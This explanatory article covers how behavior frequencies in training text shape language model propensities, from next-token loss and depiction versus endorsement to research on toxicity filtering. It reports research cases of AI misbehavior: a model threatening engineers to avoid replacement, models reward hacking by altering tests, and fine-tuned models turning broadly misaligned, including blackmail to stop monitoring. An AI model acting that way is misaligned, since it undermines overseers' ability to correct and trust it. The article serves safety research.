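# How the frequency of a behavior in training text relates to a language model's propensity to produce it

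## What a language model learns from how often something appears

A language model is a computer program that estimates which words are likely to come next in a piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. These models get most of their training from a corpus, a very large collection of web pages, books, articles, forum posts, computer code and other writing. People write about nearly everything they do, so a corpus contains threats, insults, lies and scams, as well as many stories in which machines turn against their makers.

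Many people suppose that the amount of training text showing a behavior is related to how the finished model behaves. The corpus frequency of a behavior is how often it appears in the training text, as a count or as a share of documents or tokens. The model's propensity, or disposition, is how likely it is to produce the behavior in a stated range of situations. How well corpus frequency predicts propensity depends on how frequencies affect what the model learns during training, and fairly simple mathematics explains much of that effect.

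### Tokens and the prediction task

Before a model can process text, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Language Model Behavior*, a survey of more than 250 studies, Chang and Bergen (2023) give the example of "This is preposterous!", which might become six tokens, three of them fragments of the last word. A model's vocabulary generally holds between 30,000 and 250,000 tokens. Given a stretch of text, called the context, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary that it comes next. After "The food was", a decent model assigns high probabilities to words like "delicious" and "bland" and a very low one to "Tuesday".

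The text itself supplies the right answers for training. The training program gives the model the beginning of a real passage, compares the model's probabilities with the token that comes next, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to raise the probability of that token. It repeats this step an enormous number of times. Nobody has to label the passages as good or bad, and an author's attitude toward a threat enters the training only as more text.

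To produce writing, a program runs the model, picks a token, adds it to the context and repeats. Chang and Bergen describe several ways of picking. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while temperature sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, which a setting can make more or less even. The choice of method can change how the same model behaves. If a threatening token has a probability of 30% and a harmless one has 70%, sampling from the unadjusted probabilities picks the threatening token about three times in ten, while greedy decoding never picks it.

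### The stages of training

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the making of a model into stages. Developers first collect and clean the data, often filtering it to reduce harmful content, so the frequencies in a corpus already reflect their decisions. The model then learns to predict general text in pretraining, the first and largest training stage. The result is a base model, which continues documents. If the context is an exam question, it may produce an answer or more exam questions.

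Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on example conversations or on people's preferences between replies, or they use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own outputs and makes high-scoring ones more likely.

Many developers now add a stage called midtraining between pretraining and fine-tuning, which uses selected or model-written documents. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it to mean a phase that mixes general text with more specialized material, such as code, mathematics and text in the form of instructions. Midtraining is typically shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning.

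Most companies keep the details of their training data private, but the Allen Institute for AI published everything for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of midtraining, and 50 or 100 billion to adapt the model to long documents. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 45 billion tokens for post-training. By these figures, pretraining accounts for roughly 97% of the tokens and post-training for less than 1%.

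Those percentages don't measure how much each stage influences the model. Post-training data consist largely of exchanges like those users will later have with the model, while most pretraining text looks nothing like a conversation with an assistant. The stages also overlap in content. Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data and written-out reasoning into midtraining to prepare for post-training, so the Olmo 3 base models had already trained on assistant-like text before post-training began.

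### The training loss and its minimum

Training tries to make a number called the loss as small as possible. For a single prediction, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The cross-entropy loss is the average of these losses over the whole corpus.

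It helps to sort the average by context. Let π(c) be the share of positions in the corpus at which the context is c. Let p(w | c) be the fraction of those positions at which token w comes next, and let q(w | c) be the probability that the model gives to w. The loss is then

L = − Σ π(c) Σ p(w | c) log q(w | c)

where the outer sum runs over contexts and the inner sum over tokens. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (2024) uses the same division for counts: in a corpus of n positions, w follows c exactly n × π(c) × p(w | c) times. A raw count is therefore a product of how common the context is and how often the token follows in that context, and nobody can recover the two factors from the count alone.

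Which q makes L smallest? Suppose for the moment that the model can set its probabilities for each context independently. Each inner sum can then be minimized on its own, under the constraint that the probabilities q(w | c) add up to 1. With a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint, setting the derivative to zero gives

− p(w | c) / q(w | c) + λ = 0, so q(w | c) = p(w | c) / λ

Because p and q each sum to 1 over all tokens, λ = 1, and so q(w | c) = p(w | c). The ideal model assigns each token a probability equal to the frequency with which that token follows the context in the corpus. Han, Hu and Zhang (2026) prove the result this way in *LLM Biases*, a theoretical study of models that recommend products and media. Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, prove it in one line by noting that the loss in a context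 equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and q, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

The best prediction for a context does not depend on the weight π(c). The weight multiplies the whole inner sum for that context, so it changes only how much a bad prediction there adds to the loss. The ideal model does not predict a token's overall rate across the corpus, which is the sum of π(c) × p(w | c) over all contexts, unless the context gives no useful information.

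Saunshi and colleagues point out that real training falls short of this ideal because optimization is imperfect, data are finite and models have limited expressive power. The proof by Han and colleagues in effect treats the model as a lookup table with a separate row for every context, which they present as the best case. A real model uses one set of weights for all contexts, and most long contexts occur only once in any corpus, so the model has to extrapolate from similar ones.

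How common something is overall can affect how well a model learns its conditional probability, even though it does not affect what that probability should be. Han and colleagues argue that errors on rare items barely change the average loss, so developers may stop training while the model still predicts those items badly and common items keep an early advantage. Their argument is theoretical and concerns recommendation systems, but the point about averages should apply wherever developers judge progress by average loss.

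### An invented example

All the figures in this example are invented. A corpus has 1,000,000 passages, of which 10,000 contain a threat. Crime fiction makes up 30,000 of the passages and contains 9,000 of the threats. The other 1,000 threats are scattered through the remaining 970,000 passages.

| Kind of passage | Passages | Passages with a threat | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime fiction | 30,000 | 9,000 | 30% |
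| Everything else | 970,000 | 1,000 | about 0.1% |
| Whole corpus | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1% |

The 1% is the corpus frequency of threats. The 30% and the 0.1% are conditional frequencies, meaning how often the behavior appears in one kind of context. If genre is the only useful clue, an ideal model predicts a threat with 30% probability when the context reads like a crime novel and about 0.1% when it reads like a recipe or a tax form. It predicts 1% only when the context gives no hint of its genre, such as before the first word of a document.

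Training strongly favors a model that adjusts its predictions to the genre. If each passage is treated as a single yes-or-no prediction of whether the behavior appears, a model that assigns a 1% probability everywhere has an average loss of 0.056. A model that assigns 30% for crime fiction and 0.1% for everything else has an average loss of 0.026, less than half as much. This improvement is available as long as the opening of a passage reveals its genre, as the discovery of a body in a library usually does.

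Suppose the developers add another 30,000 passages of crime fiction with the same share of threats. The corpus now has 19,000 threats in 1,030,000 passages, so the corpus frequency has risen from 1% to about 1.8%. But the conditional frequencies for crime novels and for recipes do not change, and neither do the ideal predictions for each.

Conversely, a behavior can be rare in the whole corpus but common in one context. Suppose 1,000 of the passages outside crime fiction are replies by an AI assistant, and 300 of the scattered threats are in those replies. The corpus still has 10,000 threats and a rate of 1%, but the rate in assistant replies is 30%. Someone about to chat with the assistant would want to know about those 300 passages, and the total doesn't show them.

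The example uses genre for convenience, but a model has no predefined list of genres. Any feature of the context that improves prediction can serve the same purpose, including the vocabulary, the layout, and the kind of character (or persona) that seems to be speaking.

### From tokens to behaviors

A threat is rarely a single token, so the result about tokens has to be extended to whole continuations. The probability of a continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. The probability of a threat is the sum of the probabilities of all the continuations that a reader would class as threats. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) takes the same kind of sum for answers to questions, grouping "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" into one class. If every next-token probability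 matches the corpus, so does the probability of a threat in each context.

Real models have small errors in every next-token probability, and these errors could grow as the probabilities are multiplied and added. Nakkiran and colleagues give a reason to expect that they often stay small. Suppose a model puts 70% on its favored class of answer in cases where that class is right only 60% of the time. Shifting some probability away from the class would lower the loss, and training should make such an easy improvement. The argument applies only if the model can predict, before it begins an answer, how likely the answer is to fall into each class.

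They tested the idea on models with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters and four sets of questions. Base models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were reliably well calibrated, which means that answers with 70% confidence were right about 70% of the time. Base models that reasoned step by step before answering were not reliably calibrated. This is some evidence that base models track the frequencies of meanings as well as of tokens. But calibration is a match on average over many questions, which is weaker than a match in each context, and results on factual questions may not carry over to threats.

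### Capability and propensity

The probability of a threat in a given context is close to what people mean by a tendency, which is different from an ability. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. A language model's capabilities include anything it can do when somebody asks or pushes it to, even if it doesn't tend to do so otherwise.

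*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) defines propensities as systematic tendencies to produce particular behaviors, such as toxicity or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In the paper's mathematical model, more of a relevant capability always makes success at a task more likely, whereas too much or too little of a propensity can make it less likely. For example, a system might be offered a choice of $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance of $30 has the highest expected value, and a system can miss it by being too timid or too reckless.

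Regulators also distinguish capabilities from propensities. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, lists them separately as possible sources of risk. The capability list includes the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive, and the propensity list includes the tendency to use capabilities in such harmful ways.

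A model trained on the invented corpus, which contains 10,000 threats, can probably write a convincing one whenever a novelist asks. It keeps that capability in every setting, but its propensity to produce threats depends on the prompts. If half the test prompts came from crime fiction and half from other text, a tester would expect a threat in about 15% of the outputs. If none came from crime fiction, the tester would expect one in about 0.1% of the same model's outputs.

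Romero-Alvarado and colleagues criticize current tests because a single summary score is sensitive to the mixture of situations in the test. They add that the score can confuse propensity with capability when the situations differ in difficulty. For example, a model too weak to write a coherent threat would look peaceful. A propensity score therefore means little without a statement of the range of situations it covers.

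### The common inference

Arguments from the amount of some kind of text to the conduct of a model usually leave steps out. Written in full, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The behavior is frequent in the training text.
2. The model reproduces the frequencies of the text.
3. Later training leaves those frequencies in place.
4. So the model tends to behave that way.

A prominent recent example comes from Anthropic, the developer of Claude Opus 4. In tests before its release in 2025, the model sometimes threatened engineers after learning that they might replace it. Euronews (2026) reported that Anthropic had come to believe the behavior originated in internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. Futurism's *Blame Game* quotes the rest of the company's statement, in which Anthropic explicitly took the third step of the inference by saying that post-training at the time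 made the behavior neither worse nor better.

Anthropic offered this after the fact as a belief about the cause, and the quoted statement is not experimental evidence. The explanation is also narrower than the four steps above. Anthropic pointed to what AI characters do in stories and commentary about AI, which is a claim about a conditional frequency. It did not appeal to the total amount of blackmail in the corpus, most of which presumably has human culprits.

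The first step only requires counting, although a plain count doesn't distinguish threats that are condemned from those that are recommended. The second step, that the model reproduces the text's frequencies, fails if "frequencies" means overall rates and people use the model in contexts where threats are much more or less common than they are overall. The third step, that later training leaves the frequencies in place, fails if post-training demonstrates or rewards some other behavior in the contexts where people use the model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) observes that reinforcement learning can pull a model away from the match with its training text that cross-entropy training produces.

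## Depicting a behavior and endorsing it

A depiction is any text in which a behavior appears, however the text presents it, so a raw count of threats in a corpus is a count of depictions. An endorsement presents the behavior as right, normal or worth imitating, while a condemnation presents it as wrong. A quotation repeats someone else's words and either attributes them to that person or discusses them as words. One passage can belong to several of these categories, as when a newspaper column quotes a senator's insult and condemns it.

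Philosophers of language draw a related distinction between using a word and mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, trace discussion of the distinction to Alfred Tarski and W. V. Quine. They apply it to counterspeech, replies that challenge hateful or misleading posts and often have to repeat what they oppose. Someone who writes that it is inaccurate to call a Covid vaccine "an experimental gene therapy" adds another occurrence of the phrase to the corpus.

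### Four hard cases

A manual for content moderators may print dozens of sample posts containing slurs, under an instruction to delete posts like them. The manual condemns these posts, but a reader who opened it in the middle of the list would see only the slurs. Something similar can happen in training, because software cuts long documents into pieces. Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, used pieces of 2,000 tokens. A piece from page 30 of the manual would not include the instruction on page 1.

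A villain in a novel may threaten people in dialogue and endorse the threats, often believing he has good reasons. The narrator may not comment, and the author's view may not be clear until the last chapter. Fiction tends to score high on toxicity. Prabhumoye and colleagues ran Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, on a corpus of 339 billion tokens, and 4.14% of the pieces scored at least 0.5 on its scale from 0 to 1. The share was 18% in a collection of books and 11% in a collection of stories, but under 1% in Wikipedia.

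A safety paper on deceptive AI treats deception as a danger, usually in mild language. But it may include a transcript of a model lying to its operators, which is the kind of text the researchers hope no model will produce. The paper also states that AI systems sometimes deceive people, and a model could learn this claim without picking up the disapproval.

Someone who insults a stranger on a forum performs the behavior, usually without saying that name-calling is good. If no one comments on the insult, it makes name-calling look normal on that forum, so it counts as an endorsement in the sense used here. If the next few replies tell the poster to apologize, the page also contains a condemnation.

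### What a count records

A program that searches for slurs, threatening phrases and words such as "deceive" would classify all four documents the same way and would probably rate the moderation manual worst.

Classifiers take more of the passage into account, but they also make this mistake. Gligorić and colleagues tested several of them on hateful statements paired with replies that experts had written to counter them. Perspective's toxicity score flagged 20% of the replies as hateful and missed 37% of the hateful statements. At those rates, counterspeech would make up about a quarter of what Perspective flagged in a corpus with equal numbers of both. GPT-4, the most accurate system in the test, wrongly flagged about 9% of the replies. It misclassified counterspeech, including replies to misinformation, more often when it had also mistaken mention for use (15.8%) than when it had not (4.5%).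 Newer models presumably do better, but developers have to score enormous amounts of text and often use small, cheap classifiers.

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes a filtering pipeline that gave each web page a safety score from 0 (safe) to 5. Two classifiers scored every page, and the researchers kept the higher score to miss as little unsafe text as possible. One of their examples of text that needs rewriting is an archive entry for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The caption describes the photograph and the popularity of such postcards as souvenirs, without praising or criticizing the lynchings. A history teacher might well use it in class.

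### What next-token training can register

Next-token training has no separate signal for approval, so a token in a threat that the text condemns counts the same as any other. Framing, the surrounding text that indicates who is acting and how the reader should view the behavior, can therefore matter only by changing what the model predicts or in which contexts it does so.

Framing can change the probability a model assigns to a threat only if the framing comes first, since the model predicts text from left to right. When the framing comes after the threat, the model learns from it how such passages continue. For example, it can learn from the moderation manual that "remove this post" follows a slur, and from a quarrelsome forum that an insult follows an insult.

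Since a real model shares its weights across contexts, training on a manual can also shift its predictions outside manuals. Researchers can't tell from the loss formula how far a behavior will spread or whether framing will contain it, so they have had to train models on similar content with different framing.

### Labels and rewritten text in pretraining

The early experiments labeled text as good or bad, which is about the simplest framing possible. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models with 124 million parameters, small for the time, on 3.3 billion tokens. They used a classifier to score every sentence for toxicity and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The models still trained on the toxic sentences, but always after the "bad" marker. When the researchers began each output with the "good" marker, the average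 toxicity score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained without markers.

The toxic text still influenced the label-trained model. Korbak and colleagues had another language model write prompts meant to provoke offensive replies and improve them over ten rounds. The label-trained model remained much less toxic than the ordinary one, but its toxicity scores kept rising, with no sign of leveling off.

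Prabhumoye and colleagues used ordinary sentences as labels, such as "This is a toxic post." They attached one to 90% of the pieces that scored at least 0.5 for toxicity, and a non-toxic equivalent to 90% of those that scored below 0.1. To test the models, they collected 25 short continuations of each of about 100,000 prompts and calculated the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. They ran the test with and without the non-toxic label before each prompt.

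| Model size | Trained without labels | Trained with labels, none in the prompt | Trained with labels, non-toxic label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 357 million | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| 8.3 billion | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.11 |

Most of the improvement appears only when the label is in the prompt. This is roughly what conditional prediction would suggest, because the models learned which text goes with which label. Prabhumoye and colleagues point out that anyone could use the toxic label to get toxic text.

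The middle column is more surprising because the rate of toxic output barely fell when prompts had no label. Since 90% of the toxic pieces had labels, toxic pieces made up only about 0.6% of the *unlabeled* text, compared with 4.14% of the whole corpus. A model that learned from labeled and unlabeled text separately should therefore have been much less toxic without a label. The drop may have been small partly because a piece with a moderate overall score can still contain a toxic sentence. The models also seem to have applied what they learned from labeled text to prompts without labels.

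Maini and colleagues went further and rewrote the harmful text. They used a model to rewrite moderately unsafe pages so that they explained the risks or the history. One rewrite turned the Duluth postcard into a conversation in which a parent tells a child about lynching and racism. The researchers turned the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why, and then turned those dialogues into articles of moral education.

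The researchers pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different combinations of this text. All the models then received the same kind of safety training and afterward almost never complied with harmful requests. Differences appeared only when the researchers trained the models a little more on grade-school mathematics problems and tested them again.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
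|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten unsafe pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

Maini and colleagues also inserted a warning token at random positions in unsafe passages. During generation, they used a search method that avoids continuations after which the model is likely to produce the token. The complete method reduced the rate to about 8%. The rate was about 30% when they added the token only during later fine-tuning, which suggests that the label worked better when it was present from the start of training.

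Condemning harmful behavior in training documents appears to make a model more resistant to harmful requests, but the effect in the table is partly due to practice at refusing. The refusal dialogues resemble the test, since in both somebody asks for something harmful. Maini and colleagues credit moral education with the largest gain, but by their own figures it lowered the rate by 5.1 points, while the refusal dialogues lowered it by 8.5. Rewriting also changed the content of the text along with its attitude. The parent's conversation contains less of the original horror than the caption did and adds a good deal of explanation, so the depiction and the framing changed together.

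### Claims that documents make

Labels and rewriting change how a document presents a behavior. Researchers have also varied whether the model has evidence that a document is reliable, and what the document claims.

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model would rely less on information marked as unreliable. They replaced the names of famous people with nonsense aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions and answers about them, such as what "xyz" did for a living. Separate training examples defined the aliases, for instance saying that "xyz" was Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two random strings of letters, one used only for definitions that agreed with the answers and the other only for definitions that didn't.

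The researchers then trained the model on new definitions with the same two strings, but without any questions. When asked about the new aliases, the model answered better if the definition had come with the reliable string. The strings had no meaning beforehand, so the model must have learned from the first stage which one to rely on.

The model learned to predict trustworthy and untrustworthy definitions about equally well, with practically the same training loss for both, but it used the trustworthy ones more when answering questions elsewhere. A marker can therefore change how much a model uses a document's content in other contexts without changing how well the model predicts the document.

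The effect was limited. In the first stage, the false definitions slightly lowered the model's accuracy, so it had absorbed them to some extent despite the marker. On one test, the model did better with a string it had never seen than with the reliable one, and the researchers could not explain why. The experiment concerned facts about people, so it doesn't show that a warning on a passage full of insults would have the same effect on how a model talks.

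In the 2025 Anthropic study *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. For example, a coding model might alter the test that checks its program. The researchers had a language model write two large sets of documents, one that depicted Anthropic's model Claude as always hacking when it gets the chance and another that depicted it as never hacking. Neither set contained examples of a model hacking a task, and both used words related to reward hacking at similar rates.

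The researchers trained several pretrained models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks meant to elicit reward hacking. In the largest of a series of internal models, the share of responses that hacked rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on the "always" documents and fell to 3.5% after training on the "never" documents. In a separate model, Haiku, the share rose from 4.1% to 7.2% with the "always" documents and fell to 2.9% with the "never" documents. Mentions of reward hacking would have increased greatly in both cases, so a keyword count could not have predicted whether hacking would rise or fall.

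However, the two sets differ in what they claim Claude does, not in whether they approve of it. Their claims are opposite, and the models trained on them may have taken the claims as information about themselves. A disapproving essay on how Claude always cheats would presumably belong with the first set. Documents about aligned and misaligned AI in general raise the same question of whether a model is responding to approval or to claims about itself.

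The comparison is also not perfectly balanced, because the "always" set was larger (149.9 million tokens against 92.3 million) and included extra statements connecting the pursuit of reward with hacking. Hu and colleagues think the size mattered little, because most of the change happened within the first 59 million tokens. The results also varied by model. The "always" documents did not increase hacking in the second-largest model of the series, and the "never" documents did not reduce it in the smallest, which had difficulty producing coherent answers.

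Even the "never" documents led the largest model to reason more about how to maximize reward. The share of its responses with such reasoning rose from 0.5% to 2.2%, compared with 7.3% after the "always" documents. Hu and colleagues suspect that the "never" documents caused this by describing the user's wishes as the best route to high reward.

Realistic post-training removed most of this effect. The models no longer tampered with tests more often than usual, and the remaining differences in hacking were small. But some influence could return. In a further experiment, the researchers gave models ordinary helpfulness training and then rewarded them for hacking. All of them learned to hack, and those previously trained on the "always" documents reasoned about reward much more often than the others.

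### Framing in an assistant's example replies

In many fine-tuning experiments, the model trains on conversations in which an assistant performs the behavior. Researchers usually vary the framing by changing the request or the system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) while keeping the assistant's reply the same.

The best-known case is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues described in 2025. They fine-tuned models on conversations in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws without mentioning them. The models then gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. As a control, they changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a class. The assistant still wrote insecure code, but training on these conversations led to much less misbehavior elsewhere.

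That is good evidence that framing matters, but it isn't a clean test of the effect of approval. Giving a flawed program to somebody who trusts it is a kind of deception, while giving one to a teacher who asked for it is just doing as requested. Even if the code is equally bad, the behavior is arguably different, and the model may simply have learned a different behavior in each case.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a general method in *Inoculation Prompting*. They add a short instruction that calls for the unwanted trait to the training conversations, then remove it when they test the model. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinarily the model would pick up both habits. When every training conversation began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English but still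 often used capitals.

The same method worked on emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues used three sets of training conversations that cause it: insecure code, reward hacking, and conversations in which the assistant only expresses unpopular tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. In all three, adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training conversations greatly reduced the wider misalignment once the instruction was removed. The models still wrote insecure code or professed unpopular tastes.

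A teacher's request for insecure code makes writing it acceptable, while "malicious, evil assistant" condemns whoever writes it, yet both limit the harm from training on that code. Both give a reason for the behavior that applies to the training conversation but not to every conversation. These results do not fit easily with the simple view that models imitate what their training text approves of.

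Tan and colleagues explain this in terms of surprise. For a single token, a training step pushes up the model's raw score for the correct token in proportion to 1 − q, where q is the probability the model already gives it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives a token in a piece of sabotage a probability of 0.01 under a neutral prompt and 0.9 after an instruction to be malicious. The push is then proportional to 0.99 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. On this account, training on the sabotage puts less pressure on the model to change its general behavior when the prompt already makes the sabotage likely.

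Several of their results fit this account. An instruction that described the flaw in the code worked, but a similarly worded one that omitted the flaw did not. In another experiment, they first taught a smaller model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" then protected the model from picking up Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction did. A corresponding test with Alice, who wrote in capitals, worked less well.

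Some evidence suggests that surprise can't be the whole explanation, because instructions can protect against a bad behavior without making it more likely before training. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), who developed the method independently in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested whether instructions that bring out a bad behavior more strongly before training also protect better against it. In four comparisons, the correlations were between 0.57 and 0.90. In a fifth, with a base model that wasn't used to following instructions, none of the instructions produced any reward hacking before training, but they still reduced it afterward. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that such instructions often failed to bring out emergent misalignment before training, possibly because the models refused harmful requests.

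Wichers and colleagues also tried the method on toxic language. They selected 24,000 replies that were both persuasive and toxic from a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's minds, and fine-tuned a model on them. Adding a request for a mean or harassing reply to each training prompt made the model less abusive when prompted without it. Four of the five requests they tried did better than ordinary training followed by an instruction to behave. "Write a very mean and disrespectful response" worked better than the milder "Write a harassing response", and a request for a reply that would trigger a moderation system did not work. The training replies were the same for every request, so a classifier that scored only the replies would have found no difference between the datasets.

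Small changes in wording could matter a lot. In a test of sycophancy, where a model learned to agree with users about mathematics, the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" helped, but it was much less effective when "Respond" replaced "Behave". The two versions don't obviously differ in attitude, so reading a framing is not a reliable way to predict its effect.

Inoculation doesn't erase what the model has learned. Tan and colleagues found that other system prompts could still elicit misaligned answers, including short prompts that merely mentioned the security of the model's code. Models trained on the classroom version of the insecure code behaved similarly. The framing mostly changed the circumstances in which the behavior appeared. This changed the models' propensity in ordinary conversations, but some of the capability and some of the tendency remained.

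### The same message in documents and in prompts

If telling a model during training that a behavior is acceptable limits the damage, perhaps the model could learn this from documents beforehand. Jose and Stastny (2026) tried this with reward hacking in *Shallow Beliefs*.

In one experiment, researchers gave a 70-billion-parameter model 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, included hints about how to cheat, and rewarded the model for passing. It learned to cheat almost every time. It also became more willing to misbehave in other ways, such as blackmailing someone to stop a monitoring system or framing a colleague for breaking financial rules. Telling the model in the training prompt that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" prevented this spread to other behaviors, as MacDiarmid and colleagues had found in 2025. A replication by Golechha and colleagues in 2026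 found no measurable benefit from such prompts in the models they tested, so the protection may depend on the model or the setup.

For the comparison, Jose and Stastny trained the model on about 56,000 documents (some 200 million tokens) that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior because it helps developers find flaws. They mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text. The documents seemed to work at first, as the model spoke favorably of reward hacking, defended the view in debates and approved of its own cheating.

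After the same coding exercises, the model became more misaligned than one that had never trained on the documents. On a combined misalignment score from 0 to 1, the runs with the documents ended between 0.37 and 0.55, and those without them between 0.25 and 0.36. The documents had changed the opinion the model expressed about reward hacking, but they did not prevent learning to hack from making the rest of its behavior more misaligned.

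The documents and the prompt differed in more than where the message appeared. The prompt was present every time the model cheated, while the model saw the documents earlier and had to connect them to the task on its own. The documents also described ways to cheat, and the model learned to cheat faster after training on them. Even before the coding exercises, it did worse on the blackmail test, but leaving that test out of the score didn't change the main result.

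When Jose and Stastny trained a model on documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical positions, the model adopted those positions after it learned to hack. They conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than override an existing one, such as the link between cheating and being a bad AI.

They suspect that their approving documents may even have strengthened the old link. One document opens with a famous example from 2016, in which an AI drove a boat in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race, and describes how this felt like a warning. It praises the search for loopholes only after that. Arguing that reward hacking is harmless means first bringing up the idea that it isn't, much as counterspeech has to repeat the claim it rejects.

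## Toxicity filtering, toxic output and the ability to recognize toxicity

The most direct way to test how the amount of toxic training text affects a model is to remove some of it, train a model on the rest, and compare that model with one trained on all the text. Several groups have done this since 2021. Removing toxic text usually makes a model's output less toxic, although how much less depends heavily on the prompts. It also tends to make the model somewhat worse at recognizing toxicity, and worse at predicting text by and about some minorities.

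### How a toxicity filter works

A typical toxicity filter scores every document with a classifier and deletes those that score above a threshold. Most of the studies below used Perspective, a classifier trained on online comments that people had rated. Its developers define toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion.

Perspective's score is an estimate of the probability that a text is toxic. As Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) point out in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, text that scores 0.7 isn't necessarily more toxic than text that scores 0.5. It only has a higher estimated probability of being toxic. Lowering the filter's threshold from 0.95 to 0.3 therefore removes doubtful cases as well as near-certain ones, including more harmless documents.

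Word lists are an older method that needs less computation. C4, a large collection of web pages, excludes every page that contained a word from a list of obscenities and slurs, even if the page used the word harmlessly. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), most developers still use simple filters of this kind, which remove only a small amount of harmful text.

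For *Apertus* (2025), an openly documented multilingual model, developers trained a toxicity classifier for each language and removed the 5% of documents with the highest scores. A fixed percentage removes the same share of documents regardless of how toxic the collection is. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filtering of harmful and sexual content, followed by separate safety training.

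### Measuring production and recognition

The best-known test of a model's propensity to produce toxic text is *RealToxicityPrompts*. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built it from 100,000 sentences on English web pages. They cut each sentence in half and gave a model the first half as a prompt. For each prompt, the model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, and Perspective scored them all.

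They reported two measures. The toxicity probability, which Prabhumoye and colleagues also used to test their labels, is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation (here, one that scores 0.5 or more). The expected maximum toxicity is the highest of each prompt's 25 scores, averaged over the prompts.

The toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations is toxic, so it can be much higher than the share of continuations that are toxic. If every prompt carried the same risk and the continuations were independent, a toxicity probability of 50% would require only 2.7% of continuations to be toxic, because 0.973^25 is about 0.5.

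Researchers measure a model's ability to recognize toxicity by checking how well it separates toxic text from other text. They often fine-tune the model on labeled examples first so that it learns the task. A common score is the AUC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen toxic example as more toxic than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

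A language model can recognize toxic text without being likely to produce it. Producing it depends on the probability the model gives to toxic words in a particular context, while recognizing it depends on whether the model has learned what distinguishes toxic text from other text. Toxic documents can teach a model to do both, so removing them from the training data may reduce both its toxic output and its ability to recognize toxicity, though not necessarily by the same amount.

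### Toxic output from harmless prompts

Gehman and colleagues tested GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and two settings of the CTRL model. The toxicity probability was between 82% and 90% after toxic prompts, and still between 44% and 60% after harmless ones.

Some harmless prompts led every model to write something highly toxic. Many of these prompts ended in an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase, such as "full of". A rude word is presumably much more common after "full of" than in web text as a whole, so a model that predicts well in context will sometimes produce one.

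CTRL accepts a marker for the kind of text it should write. Given only the Wikipedia marker, it was much less toxic than the other models, but the difference nearly disappeared when it was also given half a sentence to continue. Its toxicity probability after harmless prompts was 44% with the Wikipedia marker and 50% with a marker for general web text.

A comparison by Welbl and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 and compared its results with GPT-2's. About 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training text scored at least 0.5 for toxicity, compared with 0.6% in C4.

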